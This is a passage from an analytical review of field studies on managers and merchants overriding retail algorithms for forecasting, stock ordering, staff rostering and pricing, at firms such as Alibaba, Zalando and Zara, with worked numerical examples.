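The top tenth supplied 66.2% of the net benefit and the top two tenths 97.3%. This is weak evidence that skill was concentrated, because the top tenth also earned 62% of the gross margin. If merchants had raised the profit on every part by the same percentage, the benefit would have been almost as concentrated.

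The lower half of the range needs explaining, because overrides there reduced profit in two of the tenths and probably in one more. The losses were small. Still, if merchants had reviewed only the top three tenths, the benefit would have been about 7% larger than from reviewing everything, and each merchant would have had about 220 parts to consider instead of 730. A retailer that adopted this rule should expect a somewhat smaller gain, because the cut-off was chosen from the same results used to estimate the gain.

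Among established parts, merchants changed 79% of the low-margin forecasts, by an average of 13%, and 82% of the high-margin ones, by an average of 17%, so they did not obviously neglect the low-margin parts. They may have thought harder about the parts that earned more, as the motivation account implies, but the size of a change does not show how much thought went into it.

### Accurate forecasts and profitable ones

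The merchants' changes also made the forecasts more accurate overall. Adjustments reduce the variance of forecast errors only if their covariance with the algorithm's errors is below minus half their own variance, as the opening section explained. The merchants' adjustments had a variance of 2,361.16, so the covariance had to be below −1,180.58. It was −2,064.82. The change in the variance of the errors was therefore

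$$2{,}361.16 - 2 \times 2{,}064.82 = -1{,}768.48.$$

The average adjustment was 0.32 units, against a standard deviation of about 49, so correcting a constant bias contributed almost nothing. Kesavan and colleagues treat the condition as a test of whether private information entered the adjustments, and the merchants' adjustments easily met it. But a merchant could also produce this kind of figures by noticing that the algorithm regularly forecast too much for brake pads and too little for batteries, and the firm could program both corrections.

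These numbers also show that the merchants judged the size of their changes well. Multiplying every adjustment by 0.87 would have reduced variance by about 1,806, the most any single multiplier could achieve, and the merchants' actual adjustments achieved 98% of that. The manufacturers' planners, by contrast, typically raised forecasts by about twice as much as they should have.

However, more accurate forecasts did not always mean higher profit. The next table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts for different groups of parts, scaled by the number of shops under review.

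| Parts | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| Small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 |

Only the improvements for high-margin and new parts are statistically significant. Overrides clearly raised profit on high-margin established parts and had no detectable effect on low-margin ones, even though the error for established parts as a whole, which were 97% of the range, hardly changed. An analyst who looked only at that error would miss the benefit. The merchants seem to have made forecasts better for the high-margin established parts and perhaps worse for the low-margin ones. These changes roughly cancel in the average error, which counts every part equally, but not in total profit, where parts that earn more count for more.

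The two measures also differ by supplier size. Merchants added more profit on parts from large suppliers than on parts from small ones, but they improved forecast accuracy by about the same amount for both.

The more accurate forecast is also not always the more profitable one, because a shop either carries a part or doesn't. Suppose a part earns $50 each time it sells and costs $25 a year to keep on the shelf. It is worth stocking wherever it sells more than once every two years. For one group of shops, the algorithm forecasts 0.4 sales a year, a merchant raises this to 0.9, and average demand turns out to be 0.6. The merchant's error is larger than the algorithm's, but the shops stock the part because of her change and earn $5 a year each from it. For another group, the algorithm forecasts 2.0, the merchant lowers this to 1.3, and demand is 1.2. Her forecast is far more accurate, but her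 change adds no profit because the shops would have stocked the part anyway.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The obvious difference is that merchants overrode the software's output in the removal experiment and its input in the forecast experiment. A merchant who rejects a removal also sets aside the software's comparison of likely sales with the cost of holding stock, whereas a merchant who changes a forecast leaves that comparison in place. This explanation fits both results and may well be right, but neither experiment randomly assigned merchants to change the output or the input, so the data cannot show that it was the cause. A retailer could test it by letting merchants change the forecast for some randomly chosen parts and the stocking decision for others.

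The two experiments involved more similar decisions than their descriptions suggest, since about four-fifths of the stocking changes in the forecast experiment were removals. They differed in the direction in which merchants could override the software. In the removal experiment, the software only proposed taking parts away, so every override kept stock in a shop and was in effect an increase. In the forecast experiment, merchants could adjust up or down, and their changes almost balanced. Demand planners have a poor record when they raise forecasts, so this difference could explain much of the disagreement even if it doesn't matter whether people override inputs or outputs.

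The share of new parts cannot explain why the two experiments had different results. Merchants do well on new parts, and these were, if anything, more common in the removal experiment. They made up only 3% of the SKUs in the forecast experiment, while the estimates for each stage of a product's life imply that they were very roughly a tenth of the cases in the removal experiment. Merchants also raised profit on high-margin established parts in the forecast experiment, but lowered it on mature and declining parts in the removal experiment.

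The value of the parts is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The removal experiment covered only parts that the software had judged to be underperforming, whereas the forecast experiment included the parts that earned most of the retailer's gross margin, and nearly all of the benefit came from those parts. Merchants may be good at decisions about important parts and bad at decisions about marginal ones, whichever number they are allowed to change. But a part can earn a lot across the chain and still do badly in particular shops. In the forecast experiment, high-margin parts were removed from an average of 33 shops each. Testing this explanation would require knowing how merchants did on the high-margin parts in the removal experiment.

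Merchants may also have tried harder the second time. If the retailer was the same, they could have heard that their earlier overrides had lost money. The override rates don't show whether merchants tried harder, because rejecting a flag and editing a forecast are different tasks. The two percentages also have different baselines, since each compares merchants with the software they were overriding. The same merchants would have looked better against a weaker algorithm.

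So the experiments rule out product age as the reason for the opposite signs, but at least four other explanations remain. The evidence does not establish the common reading that people should change an algorithm's inputs and leave its outputs alone.

The two experiments agree much more closely about new parts. In the forecast experiment, merchants' changes cut the squared error on new parts by about 60%, and the extra profit per part was much larger than on established ones. There were only 521 new parts, and probably fewer than 100 of them were in the group without overrides, so the exact figures are uncertain. But both experiments found the same pattern despite their different designs, and the merchants' contacts with suppliers are a good explanation for it. The forecasters at the consumer-goods company in the previous section made forecasts for new products worse, possibly because they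 had only the same short sales history as the algorithm and nobody to ask for more information.

### Volatile demand and pressure from shop owners

*Human in the Loop* (Choi, Forker and colleagues, 2022) studied similar overrides at a large American car-parts retailer, using the firm's records instead of an experiment. The chain supplies nearly half a million different parts, but an average shop has room for about 25,000. A model predicts which parts are most likely to sell in each shop, and a handful of managers can overrule it.

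In one product category, managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations. The researchers' own account in FM magazine, *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, says that managers made the right choice in 53% of all decisions. In 38% they overrode the model when they probably should not have, and in about 10% they accepted a recommendation they could have improved.

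These figures imply that an override was justified in about 20 of every 100 decisions, and managers overrode the model in about half of those. They also overrode it in 38 of the other 80, or nearly half, when they should have left it alone. Across the whole category, they overrode the model about as often when it was right as when it was wrong.

The measure of a good override may be too harsh on the managers. *AI or human decisions* (2024), from AICPA & CIMA, the accountancy body that commissioned the research, describes a good override as one that anticipated a change in the model's estimate of how likely the part was to sell within three months. A manager who knew something that never reached the model's data would get no credit. The measure also leaves out profit, so it is not directly comparable with the results of the two experiments.

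Managers did better on new parts and parts with volatile demand, where the model was weak. They were also slightly more likely to override the model on these parts. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71% higher for a part with volatile demand than for one with stable demand. At an override rate of 48%, 10% higher odds mean a rate of about 50%. The managers' advantage on these parts therefore came mostly from better overrides rather than more frequent ones.

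The finding about volatile demand conflicts with Revilla and colleagues' conclusion that people improve algorithmic forecasts most when uncertainty is low. The two may be reconcilable, because uncertain demand lets people improve on an algorithm only if they can learn something that the sales data do not contain. The summary from AICPA & CIMA attributes good overrides at the car-parts retailer to information from people outside the company, including the independent owners of some of its shops. Sales managers and other generalists made better overrides than specialists whose main job was planning stock, but seniority and length of service made no difference.

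Managers also described the owners of independent shops as more careful with cash than the chain, and as inclined to see the model as a ploy to sell them more parts. Managers were no more likely to override the model for these shops than for those the company owned, but when they did, they more often rejected a part it had recommended stocking. Such rejections made up 37% of overrides for independent shops, compared with 7% for company-owned shops. FM magazine reports that the decisions for independent shops were worse, because managers often turned down parts that would probably have sold.

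An owner who refuses a slow-selling part may not be making a mistake, because he has to pay for it, and even a part that is likely to sell may tie up more money than he can spare. His objective differs from the chain's, and the study judged the decisions by the model's standard. But if the chain wants the best prediction of what will sell, it doesn't get one from a manager who gives way to the owner. An earlier abstract of the research, *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?*, links the problem to accountability: analysts who had to answer for specific outcomes tended to adopt the views of the people evaluating them.

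Keeping managers away from the owners would remove the pressure, but it would also cut managers off from one of their main sources of local knowledge. The researchers suggest changing the owners' incentives instead, for example by selling on consignment, so that an owner pays for a part only after a customer has bought it. Owners would then have less reason to refuse parts, although the chain would bear the cost of those that nobody buys.

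## Store managers who change automatic orders and staff rosters

A store manager and her staff must unload every order and put it on the shelves. Ordering software often doesn't account for this work, so an override that looks like a mistake by the software's standard may save the company money, or it may only make the manager's job easier.

### How the software computes an order

The software adds the shop's current stock to the stock already on its way. It then estimates how much the shop will need before a later order can arrive, by multiplying forecast daily sales by the number of days until then and adding a safety stock. If current and incoming stock total less than this, the software orders the difference, rounded up to whole cases.

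Suppose a supermarket sells 10 jars of coffee a day and the jars come in cases of 12. The shop orders on Monday, Wednesday and Friday evenings, and the lorry arrives the next morning. On Wednesday evening the shop needs 32 jars, enough for Thursday and Friday plus a safety stock of 12. It has 35, so the software orders nothing. By Friday evening 15 jars are left and the shop needs 42, enough for Saturday to Monday plus the safety stock. It is 27 short, so the software orders three cases.

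These arrive on Saturday, the shop's busiest day. The manager could order two of them on Wednesday instead.

| | Software's orders | Manager's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on Wednesday evening | 35 jars | 35 jars |
| Delivery on Thursday | none | 2 cases |
| Stock on Friday evening | 15 jars | 39 jars |
| Delivery on Saturday | 3 cases | 1 case |
| Stock after Saturday's delivery | 51 jars | 51 jars |

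Her order keeps 24 jars in the shop for two extra days. If a jar costs €4 and holding stock costs 25% of its value a year, the extra stock costs about 13 cents. If a case takes three minutes to shelve and an hour's work costs €7.50 more on Saturday than on Thursday, she saves 75 cents on the two cases. Her order is worse if the objective includes only stock and lost sales, but better if it also includes the cost of shelving.

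She might place the same order for other reasons. She may expect a Friday rush that the forecast misses, and so be correcting the system's data rather than its objective. Or she may work on Saturdays, have Thursdays off and want her colleagues to do the stacking. The order log looks the same in each case, so researchers need other evidence to identify the reason.

Real ordering rules can be cruder than this one. Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim (2016), in *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels*, describe an electronics manufacturer's European spare-parts operation. Each month its system calculated a part's average weekly demand over the last 24 weeks. For the most important parts, it then ordered up to a target of 19 times that average, which covered eight weeks for safety, nine for delivery and two for the gap between orders. If demand for a printer part was 10 a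 week for 12 weeks and then 4 a week for 12 weeks, the average is 7 and the target is 133 parts, although 76 would be enough at the current rate. Someone who knows that customers are scrapping the printer has good reason to lower the target. Staff changed the targets about 4,400 times in roughly two years, across some 1,800 parts.

### Supermarket orders moved to quieter days

Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, found that managers at a supermarket chain consistently brought orders forward from peak days to quieter ones, much as in the coffee example. The researchers used records of orders, deliveries and sales for 19,417 product-shop combinations across five shops.

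The habit varied with the product. Case size relative to average demand, shelf space, product variety, uncertain demand and errors in the seasonal pattern helped to explain it. The roles of case size and shelf space suggest that managers were trying to reduce handling work, since staff must carry whatever doesn't fit on the shelf to a back room and bring it out later. The seasonal errors suggest that managers were also correcting the software's estimates of when customers buy.

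Van Donselaar and colleagues infer that managers improved on the system by considering the cost of handling goods in the shop and the extra sales from better-filled shelves, both of which the system ignored. Handling is a large cost in grocery chains, where work inside the shops costs about as much as warehousing and transport to the shops combined. The researchers based their conclusion on the pattern of the overrides, not on measured savings. In the 2007 working paper, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues state outright that managers "improve upon" the system, but in the published version they say only that the regression results suggest it.

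The link with product characteristics means that managers are probably not changing orders at random, but it is weaker evidence against self-interest. A manager who only wanted less work on Saturday would also move the most awkward cases to another day. Her interest and the chain's partly coincide, because the chain pays for the hours. Their interests would conflict if she filled the back room with stock to save herself a little work.

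The researchers then used regression to estimate how managers typically changed an order, given the product's characteristics, and turned that estimate into a rule for adjusting the software's advice. The method draws on management coefficients theory, which holds that experienced managers make good decisions on average but are inconsistent. A rule that copies their average decision keeps their knowledge and removes much of the inconsistency.

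This rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same number of days' stock. The chain could therefore use what its managers knew about handling without relying on them to change each order. But a rule like this also copies bad habits, so if the managers had been shifting work away from the days they worked, the regression would have picked that up too. Adding the cost of shelf-stacking to the objective would avoid this problem, though the chain would first have to measure that cost.

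### Convenience-store managers who delay, rush and enlarge orders

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, which Liang Xu presented in 2022, describes a field experiment in which store managers kept postponing orders that the software recommended and rushed to order when it had recommended nothing. When they accepted a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity.

Managers also relied on the software at the wrong times. Their overrides were worst when its advice was most precise, and they were more inclined to follow the advice when it was least precise and their own judgement would have been most valuable. Xu calls this the "compliance trap". He thinks the likely reason is that managers trust themselves with products that seem easy to forecast and turn to the software when forecasting is hard. But steady sales are easy for software to forecast too, so a manager can add little.

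Li, Wang and Xu (2025) may report the same experiment in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*. A convenience-store chain introduced a recommendation system in some shops and left others unchanged. Service levels improved by 2.9% without additional inventory or harm to sales or revenue, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day.

Shops could improve service without holding more stock because the system led them to reorder earlier and in smaller amounts. A shop's average stock of a product is roughly its safety stock plus half its order size. With a safety stock of 6 and orders of 24, the average is 18. With a safety stock of 10 and orders of 16, the average is still 18, but the shop is less likely to run out while it waits for a delivery.

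These results compare shops that had the system with shops that did not, so they measure the combined effect of the software and the managers' overrides. They don't show what would have happened if managers had accepted every recommendation. Li and colleagues still argue that managers' discretion complemented the system. Managers often ordered popular products early or increased the recommended quantity, and in interviews they said they were anticipating demand not yet reflected in the system's forecasts. This is plausible because the system used a basic moving average. If sales jump from 20 a day to 30, a ten-day average takes ten days to catch up.

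Managers were more likely to postpone orders for slow-selling products, because they worried about having too much stock. It makes sense to treat slow and fast sellers differently. A dozen extra bottles of a drink that sells 20 a day are gone within a day, while a dozen extra tins of something that sells once a week take 12 weeks to sell. Optimism about popular, long-lasting products therefore does less harm in a shop than it did among the manufacturers' demand planners.

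Still, evidence that sales rose after managers ordered early would be more convincing than the managers' own account. The same managers may also have had a private reason to order too much, since customers and bosses notice an empty shelf more readily than spoiled produce. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, a trade-press article, reports that managers override computer forecasts of fresh produce to avoid empty shelves.

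### Alibaba's buyers and orders they could not change

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, had let its buyers ignore the computer's recommendations, but for some products it made the algorithm's order final. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *AI vs. Human Buyers* that stock was lower and fewer products were out of stock than under human buyers.

Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* reports that the main comparison ran from August 2020 to November 2021 at Tmall Mart, Alibaba's online supermarket. During Covid-19 lockdowns, the buyers placed larger orders, yet more of their products sold out. Suppliers were short of goods, and large orders took longer to arrive. The panic buying also contributed to the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more than customers' purchases do and disrupt suppliers further up the chain.

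Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gives the example of an order twice the normal size, for which the algorithm might predict a 30% longer wait and a 20% drop in the share of the order that the supplier delivers. Suppose a shop has 165 packs of rice and sells 15 a day during a lockdown, so its stock lasts 11 days. A normal order of 100 packs arrives after 10 days, before the shop runs out. If the buyer orders 200 to avoid a shortage, the supplier takes 13 days and sends perhaps 160, so the shop has no rice for two days.

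These buyers were responding to a real event, so in one sense they were correcting the data, but they didn't account for the supplier's reaction. Many other retailers also knew about the lockdown, and their large orders competed for the same goods. The more advanced version of Alibaba's algorithm estimated how suppliers would respond. The buyers' decisions can be explained without assuming they were serving a private interest, although a buyer who fears blame for an empty shelf does have a personal reason to order more.

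The researchers estimate that, for products with daily sales of $10 million, a simpler version of the algorithm could add $19 million a year to Alibaba's profit (about 0.5% of the products' annual sales) and the advanced version $31 million (about 0.8%). These are projections, and three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba.

The results also do not justify removing buyers altogether. The algorithm was best suited to slow-moving products, such as toilet brushes, that had taken up a lot of the buyers' time and brought in few sales. By the end of the study it was ordering more than half of Tmall's products, and each buyer had 70% fewer to manage. Xin says buyers still learn things from suppliers that the model cannot capture, and that products with frequent promotions need coordination with marketing staff. The car-parts merchants also did their best work on a small set of valuable products.

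Columbia Business School, describing later research on Tmall, reports that many AI inventory systems make counterintuitive decisions and need endless tuning. Firms may therefore struggle to repeat Alibaba's results if they use an ordinary ordering system without human checks.

### Vending-machine workers whose forecasts went into the algorithm

Kawaguchi (2021), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, ran a field experiment at a Japanese vending company, giving an algorithm's advice to workers who stock drinks machines and choose what goes in them. Each week the algorithm chose the products for every machine in an area, then used that week's sales to update its estimates (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology [HKUST], 2023). It therefore tried some products partly to learn how well they sold. In simulations, the algorithm could increase revenue.

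The workers had incentives to raise sales but were reluctant to follow the advice, mainly, they said, because it meant extra work. High performers were especially likely to ignore it, according to another summary (HKUST, 2022). Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used these predictions as the algorithm's starting values. Some workers now followed the advice, and high performers were more likely to do so than others.

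The arithmetic of a starting value shows how this differs from an override. Suppose a worker predicts that a new tea will sell 30 bottles a week, and the algorithm gives her prediction the same weight as two weeks of sales. If the tea actually sells 20 a week, the estimate after two weeks is

$$\frac{2 \times 30 + 2 \times 20}{4} = 25.$$

After eight weeks it is 22. Her knowledge matters most when the company has no sales data, and any error in it has less effect as the data arrive. But an override can repeat the same mistake every week.

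The workers who complain about extra work may be pointing out an expense that the algorithm omits, or they may be defending their own interests. Changing the drinks in a machine takes time, which an algorithm that maximises revenue ignores. If the company pays for that time, it should want the algorithm to count it. But the company may not notice the extra work if workers have to fit it into the same paid day, because they then work harder for the same pay.

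Basing the algorithm's advice on a worker's predictions does not make a machine any quicker to refill, so if he then follows the advice, the workload was probably not his only objection. He may have doubted the algorithm's estimates or wanted a say in them. But an algorithm that starts from his predictions may recommend products he would have chosen anyway, and following it would then require fewer changes and less work. Comparing how many product swaps the experiment's two versions of the algorithm recommended would help to separate these explanations.

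Higher adherence also doesn't guarantee higher revenue. The revenue gain came from simulations, and in practice it depends on how accurate the workers' predictions are. Even experienced workers can lose sales when their overrides are unrestricted. At the Chinese vending company in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, unrestricted overrides cut inventory by 1.95% and sales by 1.19%. Smaller orders leave workers with less to carry, but these two figures don't establish whether that was their motive.

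### Grocery managers who change staff rosters

Rostering software converts a demand forecast into staff hours, much as ordering software converts a forecast into cases of stock. If the forecast is 300 customers in an hour and a cashier can serve 50, the software schedules six cashiers. A manager who expects more customers can raise the forecast to 350, and the software will schedule a seventh cashier. She can also keep the forecast and add the seventh cashier herself, perhaps because one of the six is new and slow.

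Caleb Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo used five years of administrative records from more than 500 shops at a large grocery retailer to study whether head office should let managers override an AI tool's forecasts and rosters (working paper, April 2024 version, in Harvard Business School's *Publications* list). Kwon (2024), in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, describes the work as examining how managers can increase labour productivity by overriding the tool. This is evidence for some discretion, but it does not mean that the average override helps.

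Store records don't include what sales would have been without the manager's change, so a harmful override can look helpful. Suppose the software schedules 200 hours of work for a day on which it expects $40,000 in sales, or $200 an hour. The manager hears that a rival shop will be closed and adds 20 hours. Sales reach $48,000, or $218 an hour, which looks like a 9% rise in productivity. But if sales would have been $47,000 with the original roster, or $235 an hour, her override lowered productivity by 7%.

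Kwon and Raman argue elsewhere in the dissertation that inconsistent schedules may help managers match staff to demand but can increase lateness and absence. A roster that fits the forecast perfectly may therefore still leave the store short-staffed, because some employees arrive late or not at all.

An experiment at Gap, the American clothing chain, suggests how large this cost is. Over nine months in 2015 and 2016, the company gave staff in randomly chosen shops more predictable schedules. Productivity rose by 5.1%, as sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. The experiment did not test overrides of rostering software, but it means that a manager who keeps a cashier on her usual Tuesday shift, against the software's advice, may be accounting for a benefit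 that the software's objective leaves out. She may instead be doing a friend a favour. If she is correcting the software, we would expect her to protect regular shifts for most of her staff, and lateness to fall.

Managers also change rosters to account for information the software lacks. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* mentions new recruits' availability, late changes to deliveries and visits from head office. One Gap manager had four days' notice of such a visit and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare the shop. She was correcting for missing data, but the extra hours may not have helped customers, and she had an obvious interest in impressing her bosses.

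Belk, an American department-store chain, is sometimes cited as an example of successful overrides. UNC Kenan-Flagler, the University of North Carolina's business school, reports that Belk's gross profit rose by 2% within a few months after it began combining automated schedules with human overrides. Belk used overrides about half the time. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so it is weak evidence that the overrides helped.

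Better evidence about managers' motives comes from a change in their pay. *Managerial Incentives, Operational Decisions, and Firm Outcomes* examines a retail chain that gave corporate goals more weight in store managers' incentives. Store performance worsened, mainly because managers put in less effort. They made worse sales forecasts and staffing plans, and they adjusted those plans less well when they received new information about demand. The managers presumably knew as much about their shops as before, so good decisions also depended on having a reason to use that knowledge.

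Incentives can also lead managers to put effort into the wrong thing. Managers in Amazon's warehouses repeatedly overrode software that allocates workers, particularly when it seemed to leave their own area short of staff, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. Many thought that a warehouse changes too quickly for the software to make good recommendations. They may be right, but a manager whose bosses judge her by her own area's output would want to keep her workers either way. Amazon could test whether these overrides help the whole warehouse by randomly blocking some of them and measuring its total output.

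## Managers who overrule pricing algorithms

Zalando has blocked some of its managers' discounts at random, a kind of test that Amazon could use. According to Huelden and colleagues, overrides set about 7% of Zalando's daily prices at the time and accounted for 15% of its revenue but only 7% of its profit. The managers were selling a lot of clothes at thin margins. The overrides weren't necessarily mistakes, because the same clothes might have earned even less at the algorithm's prices.

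### How Zalando sets a discount

Every product starts at full price. Software later sets its discount each week in each country, between 0% and 70%. A forecasting model estimates how many units the product would sell there at 15 discount levels. An optimiser then chooses the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Limits on the optimiser, such as a maximum discount and a cap on how far a price can move in one week, keep an uncertain forecast from producing an extreme price.

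Category managers see the algorithm's result and can lower a price but not raise it. An average category contains about 39,000 products, so they pick out those whose prices they think they can improve. They often cut prices to clear stock that is selling more slowly than planned. Pricing managers in each country then approve the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's plans, so nobody reviews individual overrides.

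A category manager's discount applies in every country. Suppose a pair of boots costs Zalando €50 and has a full price of €100. The discount is now 10% in Germany and Finland, and a guardrail stops the algorithm from changing it by more than 10 percentage points a week. The forecasts are as follows.

| Discount | Profit per pair | German sales | German profit | Finnish sales | Finnish profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
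| 10% | €40 | 100 | €4,000 | 50 | €2,000 |
| 20% | €30 | 150 | €4,500 | 60 | €1,800 |
| 30% | €20 | 260 | €5,200 | 70 | €1,400 |

The algorithm chooses 20% in Germany and 10% in Finland, for a total profit of €6,500. A category manager who thinks the style is fading proposes 30% everywhere, which would earn €6,600. Her override gains €700 in Germany and loses €600 in Finland. If Zalando accepted it in Germany and blocked it in Finland, the boots would earn €7,200.

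### Sorting overrides by predicted margin

Huelden and colleagues ranked the overrides by comparing the profit margin that Zalando's own forecasts predicted at the manager's price with the margin predicted at the algorithm's price. The German discount on the boots would rank high and the Finnish one low. Zalando already used this measure to judge pricing efficiency, but had never applied it to people's decisions.

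The algorithm's forecasts could favour a price that the algorithm didn't choose, probably because of the guardrails. In the example, 30% is the most profitable German discount in the forecast, but the optimiser cannot reach it this week and the manager can. Huelden and colleagues believe that in the best overrides, the manager went past a guardrail and the forecast supported the decision.

If they are right, it is less clear how much the managers' knowledge of fashion contributed, because Zalando could get the same German price by loosening the guardrail. But the guardrail exists because forecasts of unusual prices are unreliable, and a manager who independently wants the same price gives the company a reason to trust that forecast. Zalando could test whether the managers' judgment mattered by letting the algorithm pass its guardrails on a random sample of products that no manager had picked,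 and checking whether those discounts did as well.

The ranking is also only as good as the forecasts. Gouttes (2024) explained in a conference talk, *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, that Zalando never discounts its best-sellers heavily, while products that sell poorly get very large discounts. A model trained on these sales has to estimate how a best-seller would do at 40% off, and may base the estimate on products that few people wanted at any price. A manager who can predict demand better could propose an excellent discount and still get a low rank.

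A manager's override also affects the demand data from which the algorithm later learns, according to CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of theoretical work by one of its advisers and three co-authors. An unusual discount could therefore give the algorithm useful data even if it loses money, though a manager's choices are a less reliable source than random price tests.

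### What happened when Zalando blocked the overrides

To limit the commercial risk, the first experiment covered only the half of the overrides with the worst predicted margins. It included 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. Where Zalando blocked the override, prices were about 36% higher (the paper reports 30%, but its estimate of 0.305 is in logarithms). Zalando sold 65% fewer units of these products and earned 60% less revenue from them, but made 237% more profit on them.

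That last figure is so large because the starting profit was close to zero. The researchers divided the change in profit by the absolute value of the profit with overrides. If some products lose €100 with the managers' discounts and earn €137 without them, the change is €237, or 237%. A rise in profit from €100 to €337 would give the same percentage.

The paper's other estimates suggest that something like the first case happened. The researchers split these overrides into a better-ranked and a worse-ranked half. With the overrides in place, one half made a profit and the other made a loss. The published ratios imply that the profit or loss was about eight times as large in the worse-ranked half as in the better-ranked half. The paper does not specify which half lost money, but it was probably the worse-ranked one. If so, blocking turned a small overall loss into a profit.

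The ranking was useful even within this poor group. Blocking raised profit in both halves, but the gain was 58% smaller where the forecast was less pessimistic. Prices also varied more between countries without the managers' uniform discounts. This suggests that uniform pricing may have caused some of the harm, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the size of the discounts.

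The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked overrides regardless of their rank. Managers had overridden the price in about 7% of the product-country combinations. The table shows how blocking affected those combinations.

| | All overrides | Worse-ranked half | Better-ranked half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +15% | +15% | +15% |
| Units sold | −39% | −27% | −50% |
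| Revenue | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | −13% (not significant) | +11% (not significant) | −32% |

The good overrides were discounts on products for which customers cared more about price. When Zalando blocked the discounts, unit sales fell by half among the better-ranked overrides but only by about a quarter among the worse-ranked ones. Prices rose by the same amount in both groups, so the good overrides were not simply the more cautious ones.

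The estimated overall effect of blocking every override was a 13% fall in profit, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%. The effect was not statistically significant, but a large loss is quite possible and a large gain is unlikely.

The overrides that Zalando blocked in the first experiment were roughly equivalent to the worse-ranked half in the second, yet blocking them raised profit by 237% in the first and 11% in the second. The tiny baseline profit in the first experiment explains part of the gap. Blocking also raised prices by 36% in the first experiment and 15% in the second, so the managers' discounts must have been much deeper the first time. The weeks and the set of countries differed too. A firm that adopted the filter should not expect its profits to triple.

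These results support selective blocking, in which a firm accepts only the overrides backed by its forecasts. This approach still relies on people to propose prices, unlike the models in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, 2023), which were trained on salespeople's own past decisions. But managers who knew about a permanent filter might stop proposing prices it would reject, including discounts based on information missing from the forecast. The halfway cut-off was also only a convenient way to split the sample, so a firm would have to work out its own.

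### What the two-week results leave out

Blocking a discount leaves more clothes in the warehouse to sell later. Suppose Zalando has 30 jackets that cost it €52 each. At the manager's price of €60, all of them sell within two weeks, for a profit of €240. At the algorithm's price of €80, only 10 sell, for a profit of €280. In a two-week experiment, the override would look like a mistake. But at the algorithm's price, 20 jackets are still unsold. If they later sell for €60 each, the algorithm's total profit is €440, but if winter ends and they sell for €40 each, it is €40. The manager's discount is more profitable if the leftover jackets sell for less than €50 each.

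This matters at Zalando because managers often use discounts to clear excess stock, and the study does not report what happened to the unsold products. According to Gouttes, the company wants its prices to maximise profit over the year. A two-week measure could therefore understate the benefit of managers' discounts, or overstate it if the discounts mostly attracted customers who would have bought the same clothes at a higher price a month later. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

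Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, though the company had good reason to want an accurate answer. The paper gives the effects on sales and profit only as percentages, so outsiders cannot check how much money was involved.

The company also cares about revenue for its own sake. Its pricing managers are responsible for meeting financial targets in each country, so a 38% fall in revenue on the affected products matters to them even if profit stays the same. Gouttes describes a newer system in which a pricing manager sets a single number for a country, which determines how much long-term profit the optimiser gives up for immediate revenue. A manager who needs more sales this month can then get them without choosing the products herself. This lets managers adjust the optimiser's objective and react quickly to a rival's sales campaign, which is missing from the data. But one number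 for a whole country can't account for a particular style of boot going out of fashion.

### Zara's managers and their unsold clothes

Zara's managers also tended to cut prices further than the software advised. The clearance sale at the end of each season lasts about 10 to 12 weeks, during which prices can go down but never back up.

Before the software arrived, a manager looked at a report every week and divided the stock of each group of clothes by its current weekly sales. If the answer was more than the number of weeks left, she usually cut the price. Managers generally aimed to sell at least 90% of their stock. The software instead maximised revenue, which can mean leaving clothes unsold.

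Suppose a shop has 100 dresses left with five weeks to go and is selling 10 a week at €30. At that rate they would take ten weeks to sell, so under the old rule the shop would mark them down. If cutting the price to €15 raises sales to 18 a week, the shop sells 90 dresses and takes in €1,350. At €30, it sells only 50 but takes in €1,500. The software would recommend no markdown, which a manager facing 50 unsold dresses might find hard to accept.

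Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that in Zara's winter sale of 2010, managers accepted 61.0% of the software's price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries. Franchise managers set a lower price than the software recommended in 38.5% of cases and a higher one in 15.1%. Across all countries, the software's median recommended markdown was zero, and the managers' median markdown was 19.9%. Managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the software for each extra week that a group of clothes would take to sell out.

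Managers also often merged price groups to save work. If tops that originally cost €19.95 and €14.95 reach the same price, Zara's rules require them to share a price for the rest of the sale. The manager then has one fewer decision each week, but she can no longer charge more for the tops that started at €19.95. Managers of Zara's own shops overrode the software more often when they had more price groups to handle, whereas franchise managers overrode it slightly less often. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that Zara's own managers, who worked side by side at headquarters, may have felt they had to prove their worth.

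All this is consistent with the managers being attached to the old rule. They had no obvious financial reason to prefer it, since their bonuses rose with revenue. But slow sales might also make a sensible manager suspect that the software's forecast is too optimistic, so both explanations predict more overrides on slow-selling clothes. The researchers accept that their data can't prove which bias, if any, was at work.

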